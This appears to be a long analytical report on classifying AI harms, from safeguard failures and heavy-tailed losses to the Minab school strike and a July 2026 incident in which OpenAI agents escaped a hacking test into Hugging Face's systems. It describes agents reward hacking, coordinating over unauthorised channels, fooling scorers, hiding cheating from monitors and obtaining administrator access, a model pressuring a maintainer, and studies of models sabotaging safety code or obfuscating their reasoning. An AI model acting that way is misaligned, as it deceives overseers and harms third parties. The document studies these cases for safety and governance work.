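Nobody has measured how often real AI safeguards fail together, but Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for cases where shared failures could be common. They checked seven methods of making models safe against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest methods train a model on human ratings, on ratings from another AI, or under the supervision of a weaker system. Five of the seven conditions, including a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour, could defeat all three.

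Two other methods, debate between AI systems before a human judge and adjustment of a model's internal representations, had only one clear weakness in common. Combining them might therefore protect against more conditions than combining the three cheap ones. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It relies on judgement and leaves out monitoring and other controls outside the model, which may fail for different reasons.

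A capable agent might also exploit gaps without malice, simply by pursuing its objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a mathematical version of this argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. The designer's real preferences are a function r\* that scores every possible outcome. This function is too complicated to write down, so the agent maximises an approximation, r̂. To produce r̂, the designer has to supply at least I(r\*; r̂) bits, the amount of information r̂ contains about r\*.

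Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. They define catastrophe as doing worse than a threshold set no higher than what an agent with no knowledge could achieve. Specifying an objective that avoids this would take an impractically large number of bits. In their example, an agent making random changes to a power grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted, and causing serious damage would require great skill.

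If they are right, a developer could fix one loophole after another in a weak agent's objective and still have an objective that is unsafe for a strong agent. They acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking were harmless and that changing the objective usually fixed them. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can avert catastrophe and still give valuable results. The proof assumes a fixed objective and an agent that fully maximises it, but developers revise objectives all the time, and today's models may fall far short of fully maximising them.

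### Why a clean record may mean little

Suppose a type of AI system causes $10 million of damage a year through ordinary faults, and also has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The disaster risk adds $100 million to the expected annual loss, ten times as much as the ordinary faults. But the chance of ten years passing without a disaster is 0.999^10, or about 99%. An observer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the disaster risk existed would still put it at about 49.75% after those ten years. An insurer that relied on the record would expect to lose $10 million a year, when the true expected loss was $110 million.

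Losses like these are called heavy-tailed. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes heavy-tailed distributions as those in which rare extreme events dominate the total risk, and notes that little data exists for AI. In one simple case, the chance of exceeding a given loss falls tenfold whenever the loss grows tenfold. Losses between $10 million and $100 million then contribute as much to the expected total as losses between $1 million and $10 million, and so does every larger tenfold band, so the average of past losses keeps rising as the record grows.

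Insurers have begun to look for this pattern. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built indexes of AI incidents and usage. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index doubled each year, while the usage index grew about 4.5-fold each year. Over the two years, incidents quadrupled and usage grew about 20-fold, so incidents per use fell by roughly 80%.

The most serious cases have become more serious. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have also sued AI companies for wrongful death.

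This is weak evidence of a heavy tail. Trout, the lead author, works for a company that insures AI agents, and the report warns that the data are noisy and cover a short period. Twenty times as much use would also tend to raise the largest loss, even if the risk per use stayed the same.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI catastrophes costing more than $50 billion, such as bioterrorism or loss of control. Insurers would therefore have their own separate class, defined by the size of the losses and how many policyholders they hit at once.

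They also think people can control such risks, citing nuclear power. With very little data, insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. A government report from the period put the rate at one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. A short record therefore doesn't rule out a useful estimate, but reactors changed far more slowly than AI models do.

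### Duties before harm, and stricter proof

If a danger could be irreversible, adaptive or missing from past records, duties have to begin before any incident. They do so under the EU's rules for models with systemic risk and under AI companies' capability thresholds.

Hendrycks and colleagues go further and put the burden of proof on developers. Before training a new system, a company would have to predict its capabilities, explain how it would be monitored and secured, and give positive evidence that the company's plans were safe. A lack of evidence of danger would not be enough.

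Covino and colleagues called the July 2026 incident a "clear warning shot" and proposed that governments require safety cases for high-stakes deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They also want a common standard for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally, covering each model's means, motives and opportunities to cause harm.

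The developer of the model with three safeguards would have to show how often all three fail together, not just how often each fails alone. By the same statistics that apply to aircraft software, supporting a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million joint tests without a complete breach. The testers would also have to try as hard as a real attacker.

The three arguments for a separate class cover different cases. A coding agent that rewrites a test is an adaptive cause, but it may harm nobody. A faulty dosing update that reaches thousands of hospitals is a rare large loss with an ordinary cause. Few threats meet all three descriptions. An AI system that could permanently defeat attempts to correct it would, and an engineered pandemic might.

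Ordinary faults still matter when catastrophic threats are treated as a separate class. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that seemingly harmless errors can combine into a disaster or give an attacker a way in. They want companies to study near misses, and argue that ignoring current harms would let people drift into danger.

### Objections and replies

Barnett and colleagues' main complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is that its theory cannot be tested. If a theory predicts disaster only from future superintelligent systems, and treats today's friendly models as uninformative, no observation can count against it. Without specific evidence, nobody believes that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office is planning to poison everyone, even though it is possible. Chin, who takes catastrophic risks seriously, also finds that discussions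 of sudden loss of control tend to lack concrete scenarios and risk models.

The complaint is weaker against threat models that specify a capability. Developers can test whether a model finds and exploits unknown software flaws, and in 2026 some models did. Hendrycks and colleagues also predicted in 2023 that more capable systems would be better at gaming their goals. The July incident fits that prediction, because the models were looking for the answers to their own test. Press reports cited by Covino and colleagues suggest that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such an event.

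The evidence from OpenAI's later test, which was based on the incident, is less favourable. The more capable Astra never attacked the surrounding systems, while Sol often tried to. The prediction was about skill at gaming, so it is compatible with this result, but a theory compatible with every result would deserve the complaint. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) addresses the problem of making existential risk testable and breaks a catastrophe into a sequence of failures in alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and recovery. Researchers could investigate many of these separately, even though nobody can run the whole sequence as an experiment.

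Another worry is that an official or company that controls the label "catastrophic" can stretch it to justify secrecy or to keep rivals away from the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues propose restricted access to the most dangerous models, internal reviews that could block publication of research, and possibly public control of general-purpose AI. They also list an unshakable totalitarian regime among the existential risks, so they recognise that a remedy could become a danger. Their safeguards include external audits and dividing control so that nobody has undue influence.

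Restrictions on AI models can hurt defenders. Hugging Face reported that limits in leading commercial models hampered its response to an attack. Covino and colleagues would give government agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure special access to strong cyber models. This would help those defenders, but officials would decide who counts as a defender. A narrow definition of catastrophic threats, with published criteria, an outside check and an expiry date, would limit the opportunity for abuse. Those safeguards may not be enough if the evidence for a classification is secret.

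Security engineers can object that they already deal with adaptive opponents. They hire people to attack their own systems, restrict what each program can reach, and plan for successful intrusions. A monitor that stops an attacker after ten attempts reduces the chance of a breach in the table from 63% to 1%, even with the shared weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend a "security mindset", which means looking for the worst case as an attacker would.

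*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of interviews about AI risk, records the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but not from an existential failure. He argues that guaranteeing permanent safety would therefore require enormously complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more. This is a good argument against promising perfect safety, but it has little bearing on intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, which the company survived.

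A more practical difference is that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. Two models with similar training might miss the same things or, as Dung and Mai suggest, collude, whereas a bank's alarm would not collude with a burglar. The existing remedy in security engineering is to build the layers from different materials, but this requires people who can tell whether the layers really are different.

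### What would weaken the view

The argument from irreversibility would be less convincing if researchers used tests on weaker models to predict the behavior of much stronger ones, and the predictions held through several generations of models. Researchers would have to publish the predictions in advance and include situations in which the stronger model had a real opportunity to escape correction. Fast, reliable recovery from attempted escapes would also weaken the argument, especially if developers detected the attempts before the victims did.

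For adaptive causes, the most useful evidence would come from letting skilled teams attack all the safeguards at once. If they rarely found a way past every layer, and adding layers kept reducing complete breaches, the shared weakness would matter less than the calculation suggests. Evidence that highly capable agents avoid extreme strategies, or that modest corrections to their objectives keep working as they improve, would count against Marklund and colleagues' assumptions.

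A few more years without a disaster would be weak evidence about rare large losses. Detailed records of near misses would be stronger evidence if investigators repeatedly found that several independent barriers were still in place when the event stopped. Loss data would also be stronger evidence if the largest claims levelled off while use of AI continued to multiply.

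## The view that faults and catastrophes lie on one scale

Some researchers think the same defects cause both small and large harms, depending on where people use a system, what they connect it to and how much time they have to catch a mistake. On this view, a single scale of severity should run from trivial errors to national disasters.

Suppose a hospital's dosing assistant suggests 100,000 doses a month and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If nurses check every dose and catch 99% of the mistakes, one of the 100 wrong doses reaches a patient each month. If 50 such hospitals connect the same assistant, with the same error rate, directly to their drug pumps without a nurse's check, 5,000 wrong doses reach patients each month.

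### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is the best-known account of how small failures grow. Perrow argued that a system will eventually have a serious accident, however good its safety devices are, if it is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if there is little slack, in time or capacity, to notice a problem and respond. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may be rare.

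His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The cooling-water pumps stopped and the backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the backup pumps' valves shut. A relief valve then stuck open, while a light in the control room indicated that it had closed. Each failure was minor, but together they misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted.

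In the hospitals, connecting the assistant to the pumps creates tight coupling. Complexity might come from a second program that checks each dose against past records. Once the assistant has filled the records with wrong doses, the checker will start to accept wrong doses. Both programs work as designed, and a tester who examined them separately would probably miss the problem.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, applies Perrow's theory to AI. Companies are adding AI agents to already complex systems, and the agents can act faster than people can respond. Jackson therefore expects "normal AI accidents" to become a lasting feature of business and government. He compares them to fires, which can start with an untended campfire or with a whole factory catching fire at once. Each accident might be far smaller than a national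 catastrophe, but 1,000 accidents at $50 million each cost as much as one at $50 billion.

Perrow's theory has critics. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks and a culture in which junior staff can stop the work. The theory is also hard to refute. It gives no accident rate, so a supporter can always say that an accident is inevitable but has not happened yet.

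Perrow wanted different systems treated differently. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because he thought their accidents could be catastrophic and that no design could eliminate them, but he was willing to keep and improve aviation and chemical plants. His theory therefore supports a common account of what causes accidents, while allowing special rules where the consequences could be catastrophic.

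### Small harms that add up

Jackson focuses mainly on accidents that society survives. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) extends the scale to catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. She calls the usual picture "decisive": an extremely capable AI system causes an abrupt disaster, as in the story of the paperclip maximiser. In the "accumulative" picture, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. Greenhouse gases similarly build up to a serious problem through many minor emissions.

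In Kasirzadeh's account, a local problem, such as a software bug or a false story, spreads through connections between markets, governments and infrastructure. Other systems build on the error and amplify it. Each round of errors leaves institutions less able to correct the next, and past some threshold a small disturbance can abruptly change the whole system.

The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then AI has flooded public debate with fakes, made household devices easy to hack, spread surveillance and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people do not believe officials, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

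Whether harms accumulate like this depends on how well society recovers between them. Suppose a society can absorb 100 units of damage, each disruption does five units of damage, and the society recovers four before the next. After 80 disruptions it can absorb only 20 more, so a shock of 25 that it would once have survived destroys it. If it recovered all five each time, 80 disruptions would leave it as strong as it was at the start. Nobody has measured this recovery rate for AI harms. Kasirzadeh proposes simulations to study the problem and acknowledges that researchers do not yet know which early warning signs to look for.

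The scenario also has a weakness as an argument for one scale, because it includes a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents. Such an attack is a catastrophe by almost any definition, and an attacker is an adaptive cause. The scenario therefore makes a stronger case that accumulated damage could worsen a catastrophe than that small harms could cause one by themselves.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the world is now far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That is true, but the same connections carried vaccines and aid, so they can speed recovery as well as spread damage.

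Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI development, somewhat like that of nuclear materials, alongside a network of sector regulators that would watch for accumulating harms and share data. The main demand is that people who study social harms and people who study existential risks work together, because dangers can build up in the gap between them.

### Unreliability and loss of control in one category

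The International AI Safety Report 2026 seems to support placing faults and catastrophes on one scale, because it lists both reliability problems and loss of control under the heading "malfunctions". In both cases a system does harm that nobody intended. A developer could reasonably conclude that the team investigating wrong answers should also look for signs that a model is evading control.

But the heading groups risks by how they arise, so two risks under it can differ in severity and need different repairs. Someone who can correct a faulty conversion does not necessarily know how to regain control of an agent that is working around its restrictions.

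Summaries of a broad category can also omit its rarest members. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, describes the report's malfunction risks as unreliability, brittle behaviour and unsafe outputs, and leaves out loss of control. An official who built a reporting form from that summary might not include a box for loss of control.

### The Minab school strike

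In the earlier grid of causes and consequences, a shop's chatbot quotes last year's prices because nobody updated its data. Out-of-date data may also have contributed to the mistaken missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a death toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

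The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most of what outsiders know comes from officials who spoke to journalists. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account, in which the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images had shown dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground for years, but US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database.

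The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that before the Minab school strike, an analyst's note was missed and computer systems did not exchange information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources, who said that staff, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, although the targeting platform displayed the alerts. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the unreleased review also mentions cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on the AI-enabled Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software.

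O'Connor reports that Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, so they may have spent much longer than that on each target. Even so, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review targets, and that design flaws in such a system can easily have outsized effects.

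AI's role is disputed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, and retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed humans.

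Even less is known about any particular AI model. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps other software identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not been decisive. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

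US forces had made similar mistakes before. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed 10 civilians. In 1988 the crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Minab alone therefore cannot show that AI makes such errors more likely or more deadly.

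If the reports are right, ordinary faults caused mass casualties. In these accounts, nobody meant to hit a school and no AI system evaded human control. The death toll exceeds the threshold of 50 in California's definition of catastrophic risk, although that definition covers only frontier models and a short list of causes. An outdated database entry would have counted as routine maintenance under a classification that reserved its urgent category for weapons, hacking and rogue AI.

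Perrow's theory fits the case only in part. The compressed schedule is a good example of tight coupling, but the failure was not an unforeseeable interaction, since someone had built alerts to prevent it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this type of error. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

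### Counting harm that has no event

Unlike the incident at Minab, standing harm has no single place or date to investigate. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate corresponds to about 560,000 people a week. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 500,000 and describes it as including suicidal ideation, which OpenAI counted separately.

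The number does not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some of the people counted would have been ill anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them find treatment. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who did not use ChatGPT, or compare the same users before and after a change to the model. But even if ChatGPT made matters worse for only one in 100, that would be 5,600 people in a week, and an engineer who read their conversations one at a time might see nothing that justified an emergency response.

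Gomez and colleagues therefore want regulators to monitor rates, as banks do with fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and investigates when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would have to agree on what to count, then measure it continuously and set the level or increase that triggers a report. If the share of ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis or mania rose from 0.07% to 0.08%, that would mean 80,000 more people a week. If the number of users grew by half instead, the count would rise by 280,000 with no change in the rate, so a regulator needs both the rate and the count.

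Rare conditions are difficult to count accurately. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of 800 million users, it would produce 400,000 false alarms, and a small adjustment to the detector could look like a large rise or fall in the number of cases. Tolerances also fail when a company starts measuring after the harm is already widespread, because the company will treat that level as normal and an alarm that responds only to increases will not go off. Gomez and colleagues warn that, without common definitions, developers will in effect set their own baselines.

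### Does preventing small accidents prevent large ones?

A common scale would let a regulator compare a wrong dose with a data leak by the harm each caused or nearly caused. Gomez and colleagues use five levels, with "severe" fourth and "catastrophic" fifth. They leave intent out of the decision to escalate because investigators rarely know it in the first hours. International health rules likewise require countries to report certain outbreaks whether they are natural or deliberate.

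The scale also gives developers a reason to report near misses. If the same faults cause minor and major accidents, each near miss shows developers a fault that could later cause a disaster, before it has done any harm. This idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew the numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce deaths in the same proportion.

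Later research gives good reasons to doubt this view. The safety engineer Fred Manuele could not find Heinrich's original records, and pointed out that many of the injuries Heinrich called "major" were far from fatal. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) studied Finnish construction from 1977 to 1991 and found that deaths tended to be more frequent when the overall accident rate was lower. BP's Texas City refinery had a low injury rate before an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005.

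The proportion of small to large accidents does not hold when they have different causes. Each year, a factory might have 1,000 slips, each with a one in 10,000 chance of being fatal, and 10 pressure vessel faults, each with a one in 20 chance. It can expect 0.1 deaths a year from the slips and 0.5 from the faults. Halving the slips would cut the number of accidents by almost 50%, but expected deaths by only about 8%, from 0.6 to 0.55.

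Yorio and Moore (2018), however, examined more than 25,000 US mining sites and found that less serious injuries did help to predict later deaths. Heinrich's ratio also applied to accidents of the same kind. Near misses therefore probably help to predict accidents that share their cause, but are much less useful for predicting others. A developer that halves the number of invented citations in its chatbot's answers has learned little about whether its coding agent will bypass a restriction. But records of outdated entries in a targeting database might well have helped to prevent the strike on Minab.

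### Rare signals in a long queue

Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 reports a month and has time to investigate the 200 with the highest scores. Five of the reports describe models that tried to disable their monitoring but failed and did no damage. If the score measures harm done, all five will rank near the bottom. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would likewise rank below a single fatal overdose on a scale of deaths and injuries, although it was a much stronger warning about what such models might do next.

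Supporters of a single scale can answer by also scoring the harm that could have followed. Perset and Aranda's definitions already allow this, since a hazard is serious if it could plausibly lead to a serious incident. Gomez and colleagues also give a few kinds of event the highest rating whether or not anyone has been hurt, including the developer's loss of control. That is sensible, but it restores part of the separate class within the scale.

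Scoring potential harm also requires a judgement about the cause. A billing error and an agent's failed attempt to switch off its monitor might each cost a company $10,000. Before scoring the second higher, an investigator has to decide whether the agent was working around a restriction or had run the wrong command.

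## What evidence tells a fault from a threat

The damage from one event rarely shows whether an agent was working around a restriction or had run the wrong command. An investigator has to look at the behaviour itself, and can ask six questions about it:

- Does it recur after a fix?
- Does it appear in unrelated tasks?
- Does it grow with the system's capability or effort?
- Does the system act against instructions that it has registered?
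- How much harm could it reach?
- Does it depend on an unusual set-up?

Evidence helps tell a fault from a threat only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose an investigator thinks a fault is four times as likely as a threat, then finds evidence that is three times as common with threats as with faults. The odds of a fault fall from 4:1 to 4:3, so a fault is still slightly more likely. A second finding of the same strength would lower them to 4:9, making a threat more likely. But this calculation assumes that the two findings are independent, and findings from the same incident often have a common cause.

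Both explanations can also be right. For example, the coding agent may have learned from a faulty scoring rule to rewrite the tests it keeps failing. The investigator then has to find out what to repair and whether the repair will be enough.

### The diagnosis of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, left their intended environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI gave its diagnosis that August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

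OpenAI put much of the blame on reward hacking, in which the agents tried to earn a passing score without doing the tasks as intended. Staff reviewed records of earlier training and found that this cheating had become more common during a run that contributed to the research model. Some of it had earned rewards, so the training had reinforced it. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward.

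The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, over a channel they had set up without permission. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 [(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700)].

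OpenAI ran these internal tests without many of the safeguards that surround its products. It turned some off to measure what the models could do without them. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were also not running. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. After the incident, staff built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it, and found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in production.

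METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also put a lot of work into hiding evidence of cheating from the scorer, but Greenblatt's (2026) summary notes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

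This differs a little from OpenAI's account, in which looking for solutions online was a main cause. The difference matters for classification because an agent that looks up the answers is cheating on a task, while one that studies how to fool the scorer is working against a check on its own behaviour.

The outside investigators had six days on site and records of about 1,300 agent runs. The records were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. They did not examine how well the safeguards worked or what happened earlier in training. OpenAI's explanation of how the behaviour arose and the 100-fold figure therefore rest on the company's own work.

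### Does it recur after a fix?

An ordinary fault, such as the dosing assistant's wrong conversion, stops once engineers make the right repair. A problem that returns in the same form was probably not fully repaired. If it returns by a different route, the cause lies somewhere the engineers have not touched, and that cause may be adaptive.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents overloaded an internal service, and in early July OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found in the test environment. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found other ways round the same restrictions. This is some of the best evidence for calling the incident a threat, because a wrong line of code would not have done that. But the incident could still be a fault, because the engineers had repaired the environment and OpenAI later diagnosed a fault in the model's training.

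If a problem doesn't recur after a fix, that can be luck. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes an incident in July. Staff ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. If the risk was the same in every run, it was about 8% per run. An investigator who changed nothing and ran the challenge another 30 times would then have about an 8% chance of seeing no repeat (0.918^30), and could mistake that for a successful repair.

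A repair can also teach a model to hide the problem. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor checked models' reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. An investigator who relied on the same monitor would have concluded that the repair had worked.

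Astra did not misbehave in OpenAI's test based on the July incident, though Sol often did. This suggests that better training can reduce the behaviour. But by then OpenAI had started training models specifically on cheating, broken tasks and unauthorised collaboration. A test built from the incident is a weaker check on such a model than one built by people who had no part in its training.

### Does it appear in unrelated tasks?

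When a behaviour appears in only one task, the cause is usually in that task, such as a loophole in its scoring. When it appears in several tasks that have little in common, the cause is more likely to be in the model, and closing one loophole will not stop the behaviour.

The evidence here suggests a general tendency. Fortune (2026) reported that Sol tried to cheat so often in a separate set of coding tests that METR could not confidently assess its abilities. OpenAI also found examples in training that were unrelated to hacking. One agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no tool for doing so, so it took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time from there. The problem goes beyond OpenAI. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat.

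However, all of these tasks have a score or a required result, so they may be more closely related than they look. A model that had learned only to pursue high scores would cheat on all of them but might behave well elsewhere. Testing for a broader problem requires tasks in which the model gains nothing by cheating.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They took a model that had not yet had safety training and taught it ways to cheat on programming tests, either through extra training documents or through its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew were open to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point, it began to do worse on all their measures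 of misalignment, though they had not trained it in any of the other behaviours they measured.

When the researchers asked the model to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide harmful aims. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts then made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned when working as an agent, so testing it only in chats would have suggested that the training had fixed the problem.

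One remedy the researchers tried was to change a line in the training instructions so that cheating counted as acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Their explanation is that the model had been learning from its cheating that it was the kind of system that breaks rules. If that is right, an engineering fault such as a scoring loophole can produce behaviour that should be classified as a threat, and developers can prevent much of the damage during training.

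The study shows that this can happen, but it is weaker evidence of how often it does, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked vulnerable tasks. OpenAI's training also rewarded cheating, so a similar effect in its research model is plausible. But a generally malicious model would probably have tried to deceive people more often than the METR and Redwood Research investigators observed.

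### Does it grow with capability or effort?

Most engineering faults become rarer as a product improves. A behaviour is more worrying if it becomes more common as models get more capable or work longer on a task, because developers are increasing both capability and task length. If the rate does not depend on capability, it probably depends on how each developer trains its models, which the developer can change.

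In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the unauthorised communication when their tasks were harder and when they reasoned more. Some had reasoning budgets far beyond those in OpenAI's products. But AISI compared models from several developers and saw no clear trend in cheating as capability increased. It concluded that training methods, including alignment training, shape the behaviour substantially. Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's test, which fits that conclusion.

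An agent may break more rules in longer runs because it has more chances to, even if its tendency to break them at each step never changes. Investigators should therefore compare rates per step as well as per run. A rising rate per step would suggest that the agent turns to worse methods as the permitted ones fail. OpenAI describes this pattern, but a higher participation rate among agents that worked longer does not prove it.

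Serious incidents can also become more common without changing the total much. OpenAI's reviewers found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level during one training run, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Even if the rate of cheating stays constant, the risk can grow as models improve, because a more capable model can do more damage each time and may be harder to catch.

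### Does the system act against instructions it has registered?

The difference between an accident and misalignment is whether the agent had registered the instruction it broke. Clearer instructions should prevent a repeat of an accident, but they probably won't help with misalignment.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI quotes one agent that reasoned "This is arguably unauthorized" and then went back to trying to solve its task. Another stopped because its instructions did not cover real systems, but resumed after a different agent told it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. Other agents called the activity unethical and refused to take part.

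Most of this evidence supports "threat", because the models had registered the limits but did not keep to them. But the refusals and the agent that waited for permission suggest that training had given the models some working restraints without teaching them whose permission counts. OpenAI treats that gap as repairable and is building training exercises to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

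Written reasoning is unreliable evidence of what a system has registered. In AISI's tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. When AISI staff asked about it afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. An investigator who relied on the models' own statements would have attributed many of these cases to misunderstanding.

AISI's July incident shows how a model's stated misunderstanding can mislead. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. The model's reasoning often included the claim that its targets were part of a simulation. If sincere, that claim would make the episode look like a factual mistake.

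Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 again frequently claimed that the people were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model describes the situation as a test in its reasoning.

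### How much harm could it reach?

The potential harm determines how serious a wrong answer to the other questions would be, but it isn't evidence of the cause. An investigator can take a few weeks to find out why an agent misbehaved if it can reach only a practice database, but if it can reach a hospital's drug pumps, someone should disconnect it before the investigation starts.

The agents did modest harm at Hugging Face. They obtained a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers. But the agents also gained administrator-level access to some systems at both companies, which a hostile person could have used to do far more harm. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that current models make loss of control possible.

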